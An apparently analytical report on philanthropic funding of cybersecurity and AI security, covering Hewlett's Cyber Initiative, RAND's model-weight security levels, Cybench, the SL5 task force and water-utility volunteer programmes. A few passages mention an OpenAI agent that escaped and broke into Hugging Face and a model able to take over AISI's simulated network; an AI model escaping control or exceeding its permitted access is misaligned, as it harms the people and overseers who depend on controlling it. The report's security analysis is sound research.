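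Some of the best ideas cost very little. One academic spent about $5,000 to bring a senior official from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to a university. The official heard about ten research topics and then explained what the agency was struggling with, which led to research that was more useful to policymakers. Interviewees also thought highly of fellowships that put technical people inside government. Hewlett had paid for Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford computer scientist, to spend 18 months in the FCC's enforcement division, and he believed he was having more influence there than before. Several interviewees thought isolated fellows would change little, and Camber suggested a group of about twenty.

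Camber also found that people saw the network as left-leaning, which limited its influence with Republicans just as they took control of the White House and Congress. Even *Keys Under Doormats*, a widely admired MIT report on encryption, had barely reached conservative policymakers. Camber advised Hewlett to fund more credible groups on the right, and Hewlett later chose R Street, a free-market think tank, as an anchor grantee.

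Hewlett also followed some of the other advice by concentrating its think-tank money on fewer organisations. But Camber had favoured mid-sized grants, and giving $5–6 million to a tribal community college raises the same question about capacity that Camber had asked about MIT. Hewlett may have decided that a new degree needs that much money up front.

Several interviewees said that officials listened politely to experts and then did nothing, because they faced no outside pressure to act. An experienced advocate said that having "something to say or propose" was the last step to influence, after public pressure and access to the right people. If so, Hewlett was mainly funding that last step. Camber considered whether Hewlett should campaign on two or three issues, but advised waiting until the network was better established. Hewlett remained neutral on policy throughout.

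### Why the final evaluation could not measure Hewlett's effect

Informing Change started work in summer 2022 and published its findings in October 2023. Its staff read Hewlett's internal memos, earlier evaluations and outside studies of the field. They used survey data that Camber had collected, and interviewed Hewlett's staff and consultants, a sample of grantees, and other funders. They concluded that the evidence strongly supported most grantees' view that Hewlett had significantly affected cyber policy.

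These sources are good evidence of how the programme worked, and they include criticism as well as thanks, but they cannot show what would have happened without the $163.6 million. Interest in the subject was rising anyway. The WannaCry attack, the theft of personal data from Equifax and Russian interference in the 2016 election all happened during the initiative, and any of them could have persuaded a university to start a course. Grantees also have a reason to speak well of a funder, even one that is about to leave.

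Suppose, with invented numbers, that enrolment at a funded university rose from 100 students to 300, while enrolment at a similar university without a grant rose from 100 to 250. An evaluator who interviewed only people at the funded university would learn of 200 extra students, but a comparison with the other university would suggest that the grant was responsible for only 50.

That comparison could also be unfair to Hewlett. Larry Kramer, then its president, said in 2017 that the three founding grants were encouraging other universities to compete by opening their own centres. If so, some of the second university's 150 extra students were there because of Hewlett too. Robert and Renee Belfer gave Harvard's security project $15 million, as much as Hewlett gave Stanford, according to Inside Philanthropy. Universities may have been able to find this money without Hewlett, or Hewlett may have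 made the subject attractive to other donors. Later interviews can't settle which is right.

The UK government's *Evaluation of Cyber Skills Immediate Impact Fund Pilot* used a better design, surveying both people who had taken part in a training scheme and people who had applied without success. The rejected applicants may have been weaker to begin with, but they give some idea of how participants would have fared without the scheme. Three universities are too few for a statistical test of that kind, but Hewlett could still have recorded enrolment and first jobs at a dozen similar universities from 2014 onwards. Its 2020 evaluation included a map of university programmes with and without Hewlett money, but a baseline was needed six years earlier.

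The Hewlett Foundation called its programme "indispensable" to building the field in its closing statement, *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, but conceded that this was hard to prove and that it had both created a wave of interest and benefited from one. The concession is easier to believe than the claim that the programme was indispensable. Informing Change's executive summary refers to "significant impacts", which a programme can have without being indispensable.

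### More graduates, but not enough jobs

Informing Change reports that the university programmes Hewlett funded enrolled more students and produced more graduates each year, and that new programmes started elsewhere. Interviewees agreed that Hewlett was at least partly responsible, and many expected the university centres to last.

Demand for the graduates was still low, which was a serious weakness because Kramer had said in 2017 that success by 2023 would mean new degrees, rising enrolment and "most of all, good jobs". Extra money can raise enrolment fairly directly because universities control how many people they admit, but government departments and companies decide whether to hire the graduates. One expert told Informing Change that a pipeline now existed but that helping people get jobs needed more emphasis.

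Academic careers posed a similar problem. In 2016 an expert at one of the three founding universities told Camber that he would not advise a student to follow him, because no department would give tenure to someone whose work crossed so many subjects. Research grants do not necessarily change how tenure committees judge such work, and the 2020 evaluation found the same obstacle, along with difficulty winning over university leaders and finding money.

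As the initiative closed, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, itself a Hewlett grantee, compared 17 degree programmes at other universities Hewlett had funded. According to the Hewlett Foundation, the lessons included that students need practical work and that courses have to connect technical and policy teaching. The advice is useful to anyone designing a course, but because a grantee made the comparison using public information, it is weak evidence of whether the money was well spent.

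Think tanks could show more direct influence. Hewlett's money helped start new research groups whose staff testified to Congress or took government jobs. Informing Change could not tell how much these groups had changed policy, because people give so much advice informally or in confidence. It also found that the divide between technical and policy experts, one of the three original gaps, had narrowed but not closed after ten years.

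Grantees were especially enthusiastic about flexible funding. One said that Hewlett's support had allowed it to hire people and let them learn how policy works before they had to raise funds. Camber had earlier heard that chances to influence policy come without warning, as when the FBI tried to make Apple unlock an iPhone in 2016, and that a think tank whose whole budget is committed to agreed projects has nobody free to respond. Someone at a prominent think tank said that such unplanned work was often among the most important of the year.

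This is a good argument for general support, but the Cyber Initiative did not test it. Almost any organisation will say it prefers money without conditions. Hewlett also made its think-tank grants larger, longer and more flexible at the same time, so even a clear improvement after 2017 would not show which change had caused it.

### Ten years of press coverage

Hewlett tried hardest to measure results in its communication work. It commissioned Sean Aday and colleagues at George Washington University to analyse news stories in major American outlets. *Covering Cyber* (Aday 2018) found that cyber stories had become more common since 2014 but rarely featured prominently, and that most were about hacking and security.

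Aday separated "episodic" stories, which report an event such as the theft of a database, from "thematic" ones, which explain why it happened and what Congress or others could do to address the problem or prevent the next theft. Aday told the Hewlett Foundation in an interview that policy stories were fairly rare for most of 2014 to 2017, though newspapers began to print more of them in the first half of 2017. The distinction matters because earlier research had found that people who see mostly episodic news are less likely to think government has a role in solving the problem.

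The Hewlett Foundation's *Getting past hacks and attacks* reports that Aday's team classified more than 80% of cyber stories from 2019 and 2020 as substantive, the highest share so far. Reporters also quoted more ordinary people, who made up almost 10% of sources. Technology companies were the villain in over 35% of the stories that had one, compared with nearly 20% for Russia and China. Hewlett took this as a sign of deeper reporting, though a story that blames Facebook can be as superficial as one that blames Russia.

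However, coverage fell by 87% in 2020, as the pandemic and the election dominated the news. Unless substantive stories made up less than 13% of cyber coverage in 2019, readers saw fewer of them in 2020, even if every cyber story that year was substantive. The fall may also have helped raise the share of substantive stories, because an editor short of space will probably drop a routine report of a data breach before a long investigation.

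The studies describe the press as a whole, so they can't separate the effect of Hewlett's training from other influences on technology coverage, including the 2016 election. It would have been more informative to compare reporters' stories from before and after training, and to compare them with stories by untrained colleagues. Informing Change did credit training by Hewlett and other funders with improving journalists' understanding, and interviewees thought the communication grants had done well for their small cost. They disagreed about whether policymakers and the public understood the subject better as a result.

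### Other funders and Hewlett's exit

From the start, Hewlett wanted to attract other funders. The 2014 memo listed this as one of four goals, with the hope that industry and government would begin to fund some of Hewlett's grantees within five years. Camber found few new funders by 2016. One grantee was taking money from its other programmes to keep its cyber work going and expected to cut back soon. Inside Philanthropy reported in 2018 that Hewlett was still the only big foundation in the field, and in 2021 Hewlett was publicly asking other funders to join it.

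Some interviewees told Informing Change that Hewlett had discouraged other donors. A foundation that sees $45 million arrive in a new field might reasonably conclude that its own $500,000 would make no difference. The interviewees thought others would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners early on, instead of inviting them after it had built the programme.

Their explanation, that Hewlett's large grants discouraged other funders, is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In 2014, before the large university grants, several funders had already told Hewlett's staff that they were put off by the subject's size and complexity. Hewlett also told its board that year that it had begun discussing collaboration with other foundations. Informing Change thought it made sense for Hewlett to go first, since few foundations will risk money on results that are uncertain and hard to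 measure. Both explanations may be partly true. Complexity could have kept funders away at first, and Hewlett's large grants could have given them a reason to stay away. If Hewlett had limited its share of each grantee's budget, it would have learned much sooner whether other funders were willing to contribute.

Hewlett prepared grantees for its departure with advice on fundraising and management. Informing Change expected the university programmes to continue but could not say whether the think tanks had enough money to survive. Universities have tuition fees, permanent staff and alumni, while a think tank without a new grant has to start laying people off within months. Hewlett more confidently predicted that the field would "persist and thrive". Its closing evaluation and press study both ended in 2023, too early to show whether that prediction was right.

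The later record is patchy. The UC Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity continued after the programme ended, and its work has moved closer to infrastructure. Its *An Eye on the Future 2023 Annual Report* (2023) covers AI security as well as cybersecurity clinics, in which students help organisations protect themselves. In 2025 the centre hosted a Cyber Civil Defense Summit on defending public infrastructure, according to siberX's *Upcoming Events*. Hewlett hadn't asked for a programme on water plants in 2014, so this modestly supports the case for building institutions that can choose new problems.

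Among the anchor think tanks, the CyberPeace Institute found another source of money, the Common Good Cyber Fund. Hewlett began funding Carnegie and Georgetown again, through its exploratory grants, little more than two years after the Cyber Initiative ended, so it is hard to know how well they would have managed without Hewlett's money.

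## What universities and think tanks produce, and how funders affect their independence

Informing Change found that private advice to officials is hard to trace. Tracing money to a published piece of work, and then looking for people who used it, is easier. RAND, Georgetown University, Stanford University and the Institute for Security and Technology have all published work on AI security that can be traced this way. All four have also received funding from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, so it matters how far one funder has shaped the subject.

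### RAND's five security levels

RAND is a large American research institute that advises governments. Bordelon reported in Politico (*How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, 2023) that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 to research risks from advanced AI, and $10 million in May for biosecurity. A gift of $10.5 million followed in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*, which also lists gifts of $6 million, $5 million and $2.5 million. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* lists another $2.5 million in May 2025. These seven awards total $42 million. RAND's president, Jason Matheny, decides how to spend the money, and has used some of it for a policy training programme, RAND's graduate school and a centre for research on China.

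In 2024 RAND published *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study of how thieves might copy a leading AI model and what would stop them. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at leading AI companies. They sorted attackers into five groups by resources and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing a password to an armed break-in. Experts scored how feasible each method would be for each group against a company with ordinary security. The researchers then defined a security level (SL) for each group and listed the minimum measures a company would need to stop that group. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

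| Level | Attackers it is meant to stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disloyal employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
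| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

The levels describe the odds of stopping a single operation, and RAND points out that repeated attempts make a theft more likely. To use invented numbers, if a company stops 95% of the operations from a certain kind of attacker and faces twenty of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is 64%.

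RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about whether a company had to limit access to its weights to a few dozen people or fewer. The upper levels therefore summarise divided opinion, and RAND did not present them as a complete standard. It judged that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

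Others have adopted RAND's vocabulary. In May 2025 a security specialist estimated in a talk, *Security*, that most leading AI companies had just finished SL2 and were working towards SL3, though no company had said so publicly. Sella Nevo, the RAND study's first author, has since proposed a national programme to reach the top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. The aim is for the US government to be able to protect AI systems from the most capable states if that becomes necessary.

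In July 2026 NIST (2026), the US government's standards agency, scheduled a talk on a "RAND SL3 Standard" at a workshop on AI data centres, but this doesn't mean it adopted the standard. The next month it published draft security recommendations for such data centres. According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), it was responding to the White House's AI Action Plan, so RAND can't take credit for the agency's interest.

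It is also hard to say who paid for the study. RAND thanks only "gifts from RAND supporters". Coefficient Giving lists RAND's work on threats to model weights among its successes, so its money probably helped, but the gifts of 2024 and 2025 came too late to have started a project that produced an interim report in 2023. AI companies had their own reasons to guard their weights, but according to RAND they lacked a concrete plan for the security their published safety policies called for. The gifts' most plausible contribution is a shared scale that outsiders can use to question a company.

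### Georgetown's data centre for policymakers

Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years for Georgetown University to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), according to Good Ventures. The centre opened in 2019 under its director, Matheny, who later went to the Biden White House and then RAND. It received another $42 million in 2021, and Bordelon reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy still provided almost all its funding.

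Hewlett has given much less. Besides its earlier funding through the Cyber Initiative, it gave CSET $275,000 for one year in October 2024, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University* grant page. That was 2.5% of the founding grant's yearly average. Hewlett's grant came ten months after the Cyber Initiative closed, so Georgetown's break from Hewlett funding was shorter than the 2026 exploratory grants alone would suggest.

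CSET collects data on AI investment, computer chips and government policy, and publishes it for officials, researchers and journalists. An official considering limits on chip exports, for example, needs to know which countries make the machines that produce chips. Companies that already know this have little reason to publish it. People who reject CSET's advice can still use its data to draw their own conclusions.

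CSET exists mostly because of its founding grant. The grant averaged $11 million a year, enough to pay for 55 researchers at $200,000 each, and few universities would open a policy centre of that size with their own money. But crediting the grant with a better export rule would require evidence that officials relied on CSET's data and had nothing else nearly as good.

### Stanford's test of hacking skill

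Coefficient funded Percy Liang at Stanford to create Cybench, a test of how well AI models hack. Its 40 tasks come from capture-the-flag competitions, in which human teams break into deliberately flawed software to find a hidden piece of text called the flag. The model receives a description, some files and a computer. It runs commands, reads the results and tries again until it submits the flag or runs out of attempts. A program can check the answer, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion.

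The competitions also show how hard each task is for humans, measured by the time the fastest team took to solve it, which ranges from two minutes to almost 25 hours. In 2024, the best models working without hints could solve only tasks that the fastest team had solved within 11 minutes. Liang and his colleagues also divided tasks into smaller steps to see how far a model got before it failed.

Cybench is almost certainly too easy for the leading models of late 2026. A model like GPT-6.2 Astra, which can take over AISI's simulated company network on its own, should solve most isolated puzzles easily. Once every leading model scores near the top, the test can't show which of them is more dangerous. Players also publish their solutions after competitions, so newer models may have seen some of the answers in training. Cybench is still useful for weaker models, for instance to see when one that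 runs on a laptop reaches the level that worried people in 2024.

Coefficient Giving describes Cybench as a "key fixture" of pre-release model testing and says national AI safety institutes have adopted it. Because the grant paid for a new and clearly defined product, its results are easier to trace than those of a gift to RAND. But a high score on Cybench protects people only if a company or government acts on it. Founders Pledge could cite a change in Google's Gemini after the tests it paid for, but Coefficient offers no comparable example for Cybench. AISI now builds harder tests with public money, so the grant probably helped by making a good public test available a year or two sooner.

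### A plan to keep out the most capable states

RAND defined SL5 but left open how an AI company could reach it while remaining productive. In March 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank based in California and Washington, set up the SL5 Task Force to work on this problem. According to the institute's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), Coefficient supported the project, which brought together over 100 people from AI companies, government and data centre firms. The institute explains in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that it considered the work urgent because it expected AI companies to automate AI research before they reached SL5.

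The task force published a draft standard in March 2026, with 43 security measures that add to a NIST catalogue many organisations already use. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. They focus on what takes longest to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to.

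Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connection. Inside that network, a "weight enclave" in a single building would hold the weights, run only approved code and have a physical limit on how fast data could leave. With invented figures of two terabytes for the weights and one megabit per second for the limit, a thief would need about six months to copy the weights out. The link could still carry some 20,000 words of text every second, so researchers could read the model's answers.

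The same limit would make it hard to train one model across several distant buildings, because engineers might have to carry encrypted drives between them. Thiergart and colleagues say they don't know whether this would work. They are also unsure whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can reliably detect training data that an attacker has poisoned. Current AI chips lack some of the protections they want. The draft also contains no measures specifically for models that try to escape, an omission that looked more serious after OpenAI's agent broke into Hugging Face four months later.

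The draft lists OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head among its contributors, but states that this does not mean they endorse all of it. NIST scheduled a talk by Lisa Thiergart at its July workshop. She now runs SL5 as a separate laboratory, which is building mock data centres in coordination with AI companies, according to MATS. This is fast progress for a project that began in 2025, but helping with a prototype does not commit a company to the cost and inconvenience of the real version.

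Coefficient can take more credit here than at RAND, because this think tank names it as the project's supporter. But RAND had already supplied the goal, and AI companies provided much of the expertise. Coefficient also says it funded RAND's work on the subject, so this project is weaker evidence of independent interest in SL5 than it appears.

The think tank's other AI work has different backers. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation supported two years of research on how open access to models affects their risks, how criminals misuse them, and why organisations fail to follow safety rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Patrick J. McGovern Foundation Renews Commitment to Supporting IST’s AI Risk Reduction* (2025). The annual report credits the think tank's AI risk work with inspiring an Anthropic page that tracks the company's voluntary commitments, and with providing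 frameworks for a risk map by South Korea's AI Safety Institute. Outsiders could check these claims with Anthropic and the South Korean institute, but the report was written partly for donors. By September 2026 the think tank was also studying how to oversee models that improve themselves and how to recognise early signs of losing control of a model, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

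### The dispute over Open Philanthropy's influence

Bordelon's 2023 article was mainly about technology fellows funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group of fellows from the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit it had helped create. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay the salaries of people on temporary placements in government. Horizon fellows worked for majority leader Chuck Schumer's three closest Senate partners on AI legislation, in the Defense and State Departments, and at RAND and CSET.

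Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Bordelon that attention to human extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest, so the choice of subject mattered a great deal. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight said that fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest.

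Critics also pointed to financial and governance ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended the October gift to RAND, sat on its board. Matheny had just joined the trust that helps govern it. Some experts in this network supported a licensing system for advanced AI, which Raji feared would protect Anthropic and OpenAI from smaller rivals.

Open Philanthropy replied that many of its grantees did not share its worries about catastrophe, and that rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare small ones. Moskovitz promised to give any profit from Anthropic to philanthropy. Horizon's director said the organization did not choose fellows for their beliefs about AI or send them to particular offices. RAND said its rules prevented funders from influencing its findings, and CSET said it had complete freedom over its research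 and recommendations.

These replies are fairly convincing on whether a donor dictated conclusions, and Bordelon did not show that RAND had changed a finding to please one. RAND's study of model weights reports that some experts thought much cheaper security would be enough. The replies are less convincing on whether one view gained too much weight, because a funder can choose people who already agree with it without telling them what to write. In a 2022 document that Bordelon found, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks, although it also said it welcomed ideological diversity. RAND's rules can protect a study once it begins, but they don't help studies that no donor wants to fund.

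The most awkward evidence for RAND was an email that Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher who later co-wrote the model-weight study, sent to several people in April 2023. It included a licensing proposal that he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff, and he asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the proposal was not final. The email was sent in the same month as a $5.5 million grant, which does not prove that one led to the other, but the secrecy made it harder for opponents of licensing to answer him.

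Lazzaro (2023), summarising Bordelon's article for Fortune, called Open Philanthropy's influence covert. That word was too strong, since Bordelon had found many of the fellows' placements on Horizon's own website. Horizon's funding continued after the article. Good Ventures gave it $11.8 million in 2023, and millions more came through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on money from wealthy donors, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

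Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* takes a much more favourable view of the programme and reports that every fellow who completed it stayed in policy or public service. That figure could support both a funder's claim to have built capacity and a critic's claim of lasting influence. Horizon's director argued in 2023 that government offices without technical staff are vulnerable to company lobbyists. If so, a fair assessment would compare a Horizon fellow with whoever would otherwise have advised the senator.

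By late 2026, OpenAI's escaped agent and AISI's network test had made the subject harder to dismiss as science fiction. Those events support Open Philanthropy's early choice of topic, but the objection to one funder's dominance remains, even though Manifund expects Coefficient's share of the field's funding to fall. The dispute has also spread to investigations of AI companies. TNW's headline about Redwood Research's part in the OpenAI inquiry drew attention to the size of Redwood's grant from Coefficient.

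### What disclosure and more donors can fix

Coefficient thinks policy groups need donors who share their politics or region because the source of funding can affect whether policymakers listen. A conservative senator may ignore a report on AI if a liberal billionaire paid for it, whereas a malaria net works equally well whoever bought it. Camber's findings about Republicans in 2016 also suggest that the funder matters. Coefficient is in effect admitting that its own grants can reduce a recipient's influence.

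Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and several of these organisations could do more of it. RAND could name the supporters who paid for a study. The Institute for Security and Technology publishes a list of its donors, but it omits amounts and keeps some donors anonymous. The list shows that Coefficient, Hewlett, Microsoft, Meta and the German foreign ministry all gave money in 2025, but not whether one of them provided half the budget. The institute says its approach helps it avoid government and industry bias, and publishing the amounts would make that claim easier to judge.

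Even complete disclosure has limits. A senator can learn from it who paid for a fellow, but not what advice a different fellow would have given. People can also use it as an excuse to ignore sound work. If Thiergart and colleagues are wrong about how fast a thief could copy a model, an engineer can show it without knowing who funded them. Funding should count for more when readers can't check a claim themselves, as with a forecast or a judgement about which risk Congress should deal with first.

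Having several funders protects an organisation's independence only if it could survive losing the largest. A think tank that gets $8 million of its $10 million budget from one foundation and $200,000 from each of ten others has eleven funders, but it still has to avoid offending the one that provides 80% of its money. A limit on any one funder's share, which many of Coefficient's grantees want, addresses this problem better than having many donors. Longer grants also help. CSET's founding grant covered five years, so its staff had less reason to worry about the donor's reaction to each report than if the grant had been renewed yearly.

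Separate donors can also have the same interests. Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic, and both pay for a large share of AI safety work. If a group takes half its money from each, both its funders have had a stake in a company it may need to criticise. As more people made rich by AI companies start giving, a think tank could have a dozen donors and still depend on one industry. The Hewlett Foundation, whose money came from an older technology company, could provide some balance. It wants to work with technology companies on security while keeping civil society independent, though at $20 million a year it is a small counterweight.

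Donors with different politics can help groups gain access to people who would turn them away if Coefficient funded them. But these donors may not add much independent judgement if they all take the same advice. Coefficient advises over 20 individual donors on AI safety and offers to assemble lists of grants for them. If a conservative donor funds a group from such a list, the public sees a conservative backer, although Coefficient's staff picked the group. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the congressional ethics office, made a similar complaint about Horizon in 2023, saying an intermediary could hide where fellows really came from. Donors could meet this objection by naming their advisers as well as themselves, or by paying someone else to judge the proposals.

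None of these remedies ensures that anyone funds the opposing argument, but a funder can do so directly. For example, some of RAND's experts believed that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, and Coefficient could pay one of them to review the SL5 draft before AI companies start designing buildings to meet it.

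## Paying for direct protection of water systems, hospitals and shared software

Some donors pay for people to fix basic security problems that a standard for AI data centres would not address, such as a town's pump controller that still has its factory password. The most prominent of these donors is Craig Newmark, who founded the classified advertising site craigslist.

### Craig Newmark's Cyber Civil Defense

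In 2022 Craig Newmark Philanthropies committed $50 million to educating the public about online threats, training security workers and building protective tools, work that Newmark calls cyber civil defence. It had awarded about $30 million soon after the announcement, according to Inside Philanthropy's *A Tech Industry Pioneer Targets Cybersecurity, and Calls for a New Era*. The Aspen Institute manages the effort. Early recipients included Girls Who Code, Black Girls Hack, the R Street Institute, the Stanford Internet Observatory and Shadowserver. Shadowserver may warn a utility about an exposed machine, but none of these groups sends anyone to fix it, a kind of help Newmark began paying for later.

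He pledged another $100 million in September 2024, half for critical infrastructure and half for teaching the public about data privacy and protection. That November he pledged a further $200 million, according to IT Brew (2024).

Much of this money was probably still unspent in mid-2025. Newmark had by then given more than $300 million to all causes, according to his official biography. Of that, $180–200 million had gone to journalism and work against disinformation by 2022. If the total was close to $300 million, at most about $120 million had gone to everything else, including cybersecurity, veterans and hunger relief. That is well below what he had pledged for cybersecurity alone.

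The individual grants that recipients have announced are much smaller than the pledges. The largest described here is $3.2 million over two years. Newmark also contributes to the Common Good Cyber Fund.

### Working backwards from the hospital

That $3.2 million pays for UnDisruptable27, a project at the Institute for Security and Technology. The name refers to 2027, the year by which China's leaders reportedly want their forces to be ready to seize Taiwan. American officials believe Chinese army hackers have already broken into US water systems and other infrastructure so that they could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan.

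Joshua Corman, who leads the project, explained to Congress why it concentrates on water. In *Research-Driven Resilience* (Corman, 2026), he described looking for services whose loss would contribute to deaths or panic within 24 to 48 hours, which left energy, food, healthcare and water. Energy and healthcare already have security regulations, and an attack on the food supply could take weeks to do its full harm. Water systems have few security rules and little money, and hospitals depend on them.

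The project's staff therefore start with a hospital and identify the water facilities that supply it. They then work with those utilities to find out what stops them from protecting themselves. The most useful fixes are mostly physical, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *UnDisruptable27*. A mechanical relief valve, for example, opens when the pressure in a pipe gets too high, whatever commands a hacker sends to the pump. It works even if the hacker uses a flaw nobody knew about. It also stays in place when staff leave, which is useful because 57% of operators expect to retire within ten years.

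Corman doubts that companies will develop such solutions on their own, because utilities have little money to buy them. Most utilities also don't receive warnings. Only about 420 of some 53,000 community water systems (0.8%) belong to the sector's centre for sharing information about threats.

UnDisruptable27 originally also covered local power and food supplies, according to Dark Reading. A $700,000 grant from Newmark funded its first year, which the staff spent mostly on outreach and on working out which services depend on each other. They concluded that fragile water and power supplies were the main danger to hospitals. The current phase appears to offer direct help mainly to water utilities, so power companies will benefit less.

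Newmark's $3.2 million covers a dozen communities, or about $267,000 each. At that price, reaching all of the roughly 6,000 hospital communities would cost $1.6 billion. Later communities should be much cheaper, because part of the money pays for working out the fixes and recording operators' experiences for others to copy. Corman said in May 2026 that the project was midway through its pilot, which was too early for results. The plan also includes regional exercises, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *$3.2 million from Craig Newmark Philanthropies accelerates IST’s UnDisruptable27 effort* (2025), and these could provide some results. For instance, a utility could switch off its controllers and time how long the hospital still had water.

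Newmark has also paid the institute to write security guidance for local governments, schools and small businesses. The institute studied one insurer's claims and found that its 40 recommended measures would defend against 70% of the most common ransomware attack methods (Institute for Security and Technology, 2025). That figure assumes that an organisation has put the measures in place correctly, which small organisations struggle to do.

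### What a student clinic does

At a university cybersecurity clinic, students give free help to small organisations while teachers check their work. Nurjahan, Eiler and colleagues (2026) describe one such clinic in *Toward an Empirical Probabilistic Risk Manifestation Model of Organizational Cybersecurity in SMEs*.

The client first signs an agreement that sets the rules for testing. Students ask every client the same 93 questions about its computers, network and policies, first in an interview and then in a questionnaire that covers whatever the interview left out. Next, they connect a secure computer to the client's network. They scan for open connections and known flaws, compare the client's settings with a recommended standard, and briefly monitor activity. Teachers check every finding before it goes into the final report, which gives each one a risk rating and steps for fixing it. The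 process takes four to seven weeks.

One client, for example, had no multifactor authentication on the accounts it used for files and bookkeeping. Multifactor authentication requires a second proof of identity, such as a code on a phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to log in. The students rated this as a high risk that would take little effort to fix.

Over two years the clinic recorded 281 weaknesses at 22 organisations, an average of about 13 each. Four of the organisations were healthcare providers and none was a water utility. The others included a landscaping company and a dry cleaner.

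Nurjahan and colleagues also tested ways to shorten the assessment. They sorted the weaknesses into eight areas, such as access control and monitoring. Dropping the two areas with the fewest findings removed 24% of the questions and kept 97% of the most serious findings. Dropping a third area as well removed 45% of the questions and kept 89% of those findings. A clinic could use a shorter version to see more clients, though the share of time saved will be smaller than the share of questions removed, because the scans take time too. The team chose which areas to drop and measured the loss on the same 22 organisations, so a shorter version may miss a larger share of serious findings at new clients.

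Students found 281 problems, but the count doesn't show how many the clients fixed. After the students leave, the client has to act on their report. The DePaul Cybersecurity Clinic's *Cybersecurity Services Offered* notes that students are still learning and says clients should judge which recommendations to adopt. DePaul asks clients for short surveys before and after a project, but repeating the scan six months later would better test whether they fixed the problems. In Aspen Digital's *States Are Leading on Cyber Volunteering* (2025), Grace Menna and Sarah Powazek of Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity ask volunteer programmes to improve these hand-offs and help clients find permanent support.

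Clinics have spread quickly. A network of universities interested in public service technology gave MIT $90,000 to continue its clinic and help others copy it, and $36,000 of that went to Berkeley to build a consortium. Five clinics founded the consortium. By June 2026 it had more than 60 clinics in eight countries, and they had trained over 3,700 students and helped over 900 organisations, according to the Inland Cyber Defense Clinic's *Celebrating 5 Years of Collective Impact* (2026).

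The same clinic's *The Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics 2025 Highlights* (2026) reports that members helped 713 organisations in 2025, nearly half of them in critical infrastructure, which here includes schools and local governments. The two totals leave only about 200 organisations for all the other years, when clinics trained some 1,500 students, so the consortium may not have counted the same way each time.

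Google's charitable arm has put more than $25 million into developing 25 American clinics, or about $1 million each, according to the Strauss Center's *Consortium of Cybersecurity Clinics Welcomes 15 New Clinics*. A guide from the Berkeley centre estimates that a clinic produces $12,000 to $150,000 of economic value a year, according to Help Net Security's *US states step up cyber defenses to protect local communities*. Even at the top of that range, a clinic would take almost seven years to produce $1 million of value. The Berkeley centre helps to run the consortium of clinics, so it had no obvious reason to underestimate their value. Clinics are therefore an expensive way to protect small organisations, and the better argument for them is that they train people who go on to protect others.

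### Volunteers for water utilities

DEF CON Franklin sends experienced professionals instead of students. The DEF CON hacker conference, the University of Chicago and the National Rural Water Association started it in late 2024 with money from Newmark. Co-founder Jake Braun, a former White House cyber official, had to close the sign-up page after 350 people volunteered, according to The Record's *DEF CON volunteers step up to help water sector*.

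Utilities were harder to recruit. Braun had imagined that 50,000 of them would ask for help. Many instead wondered why China or Iran would care about a small town, and some distrusted outsiders offering free help. The rural water association, which utilities already knew, vouched for the volunteers and found the first participants.

Franklin matches volunteers to utilities by skill and availability, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, and has used only people with at least ten years' experience. Some advise by phone, and others visit the plant. They replace default passwords, turn on multifactor authentication and draw a map of the network, which many utilities lack because contractors installed equipment without documenting it. They also help write a plan for responding to an attack. Braun told Cybersecurity Dive that almost none of the utilities had one.

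Afterwards most volunteers leave but remain available by phone. By August 2026 Franklin had sent 27 volunteers to 21 utilities in seven states and was still working with six of those utilities. Some had dropped out because lead pipes or chemical pollution took up their time. Nearly 450 people had volunteered by then, so only about 6% had received an assignment. The constraint is how much time utilities have to accept help, which recruiting more hackers won't increase.

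Franklin has helped about one utility a month. At that rate, it would take about 3,800 years to help all of the roughly 45,000 small community water systems in the United States.

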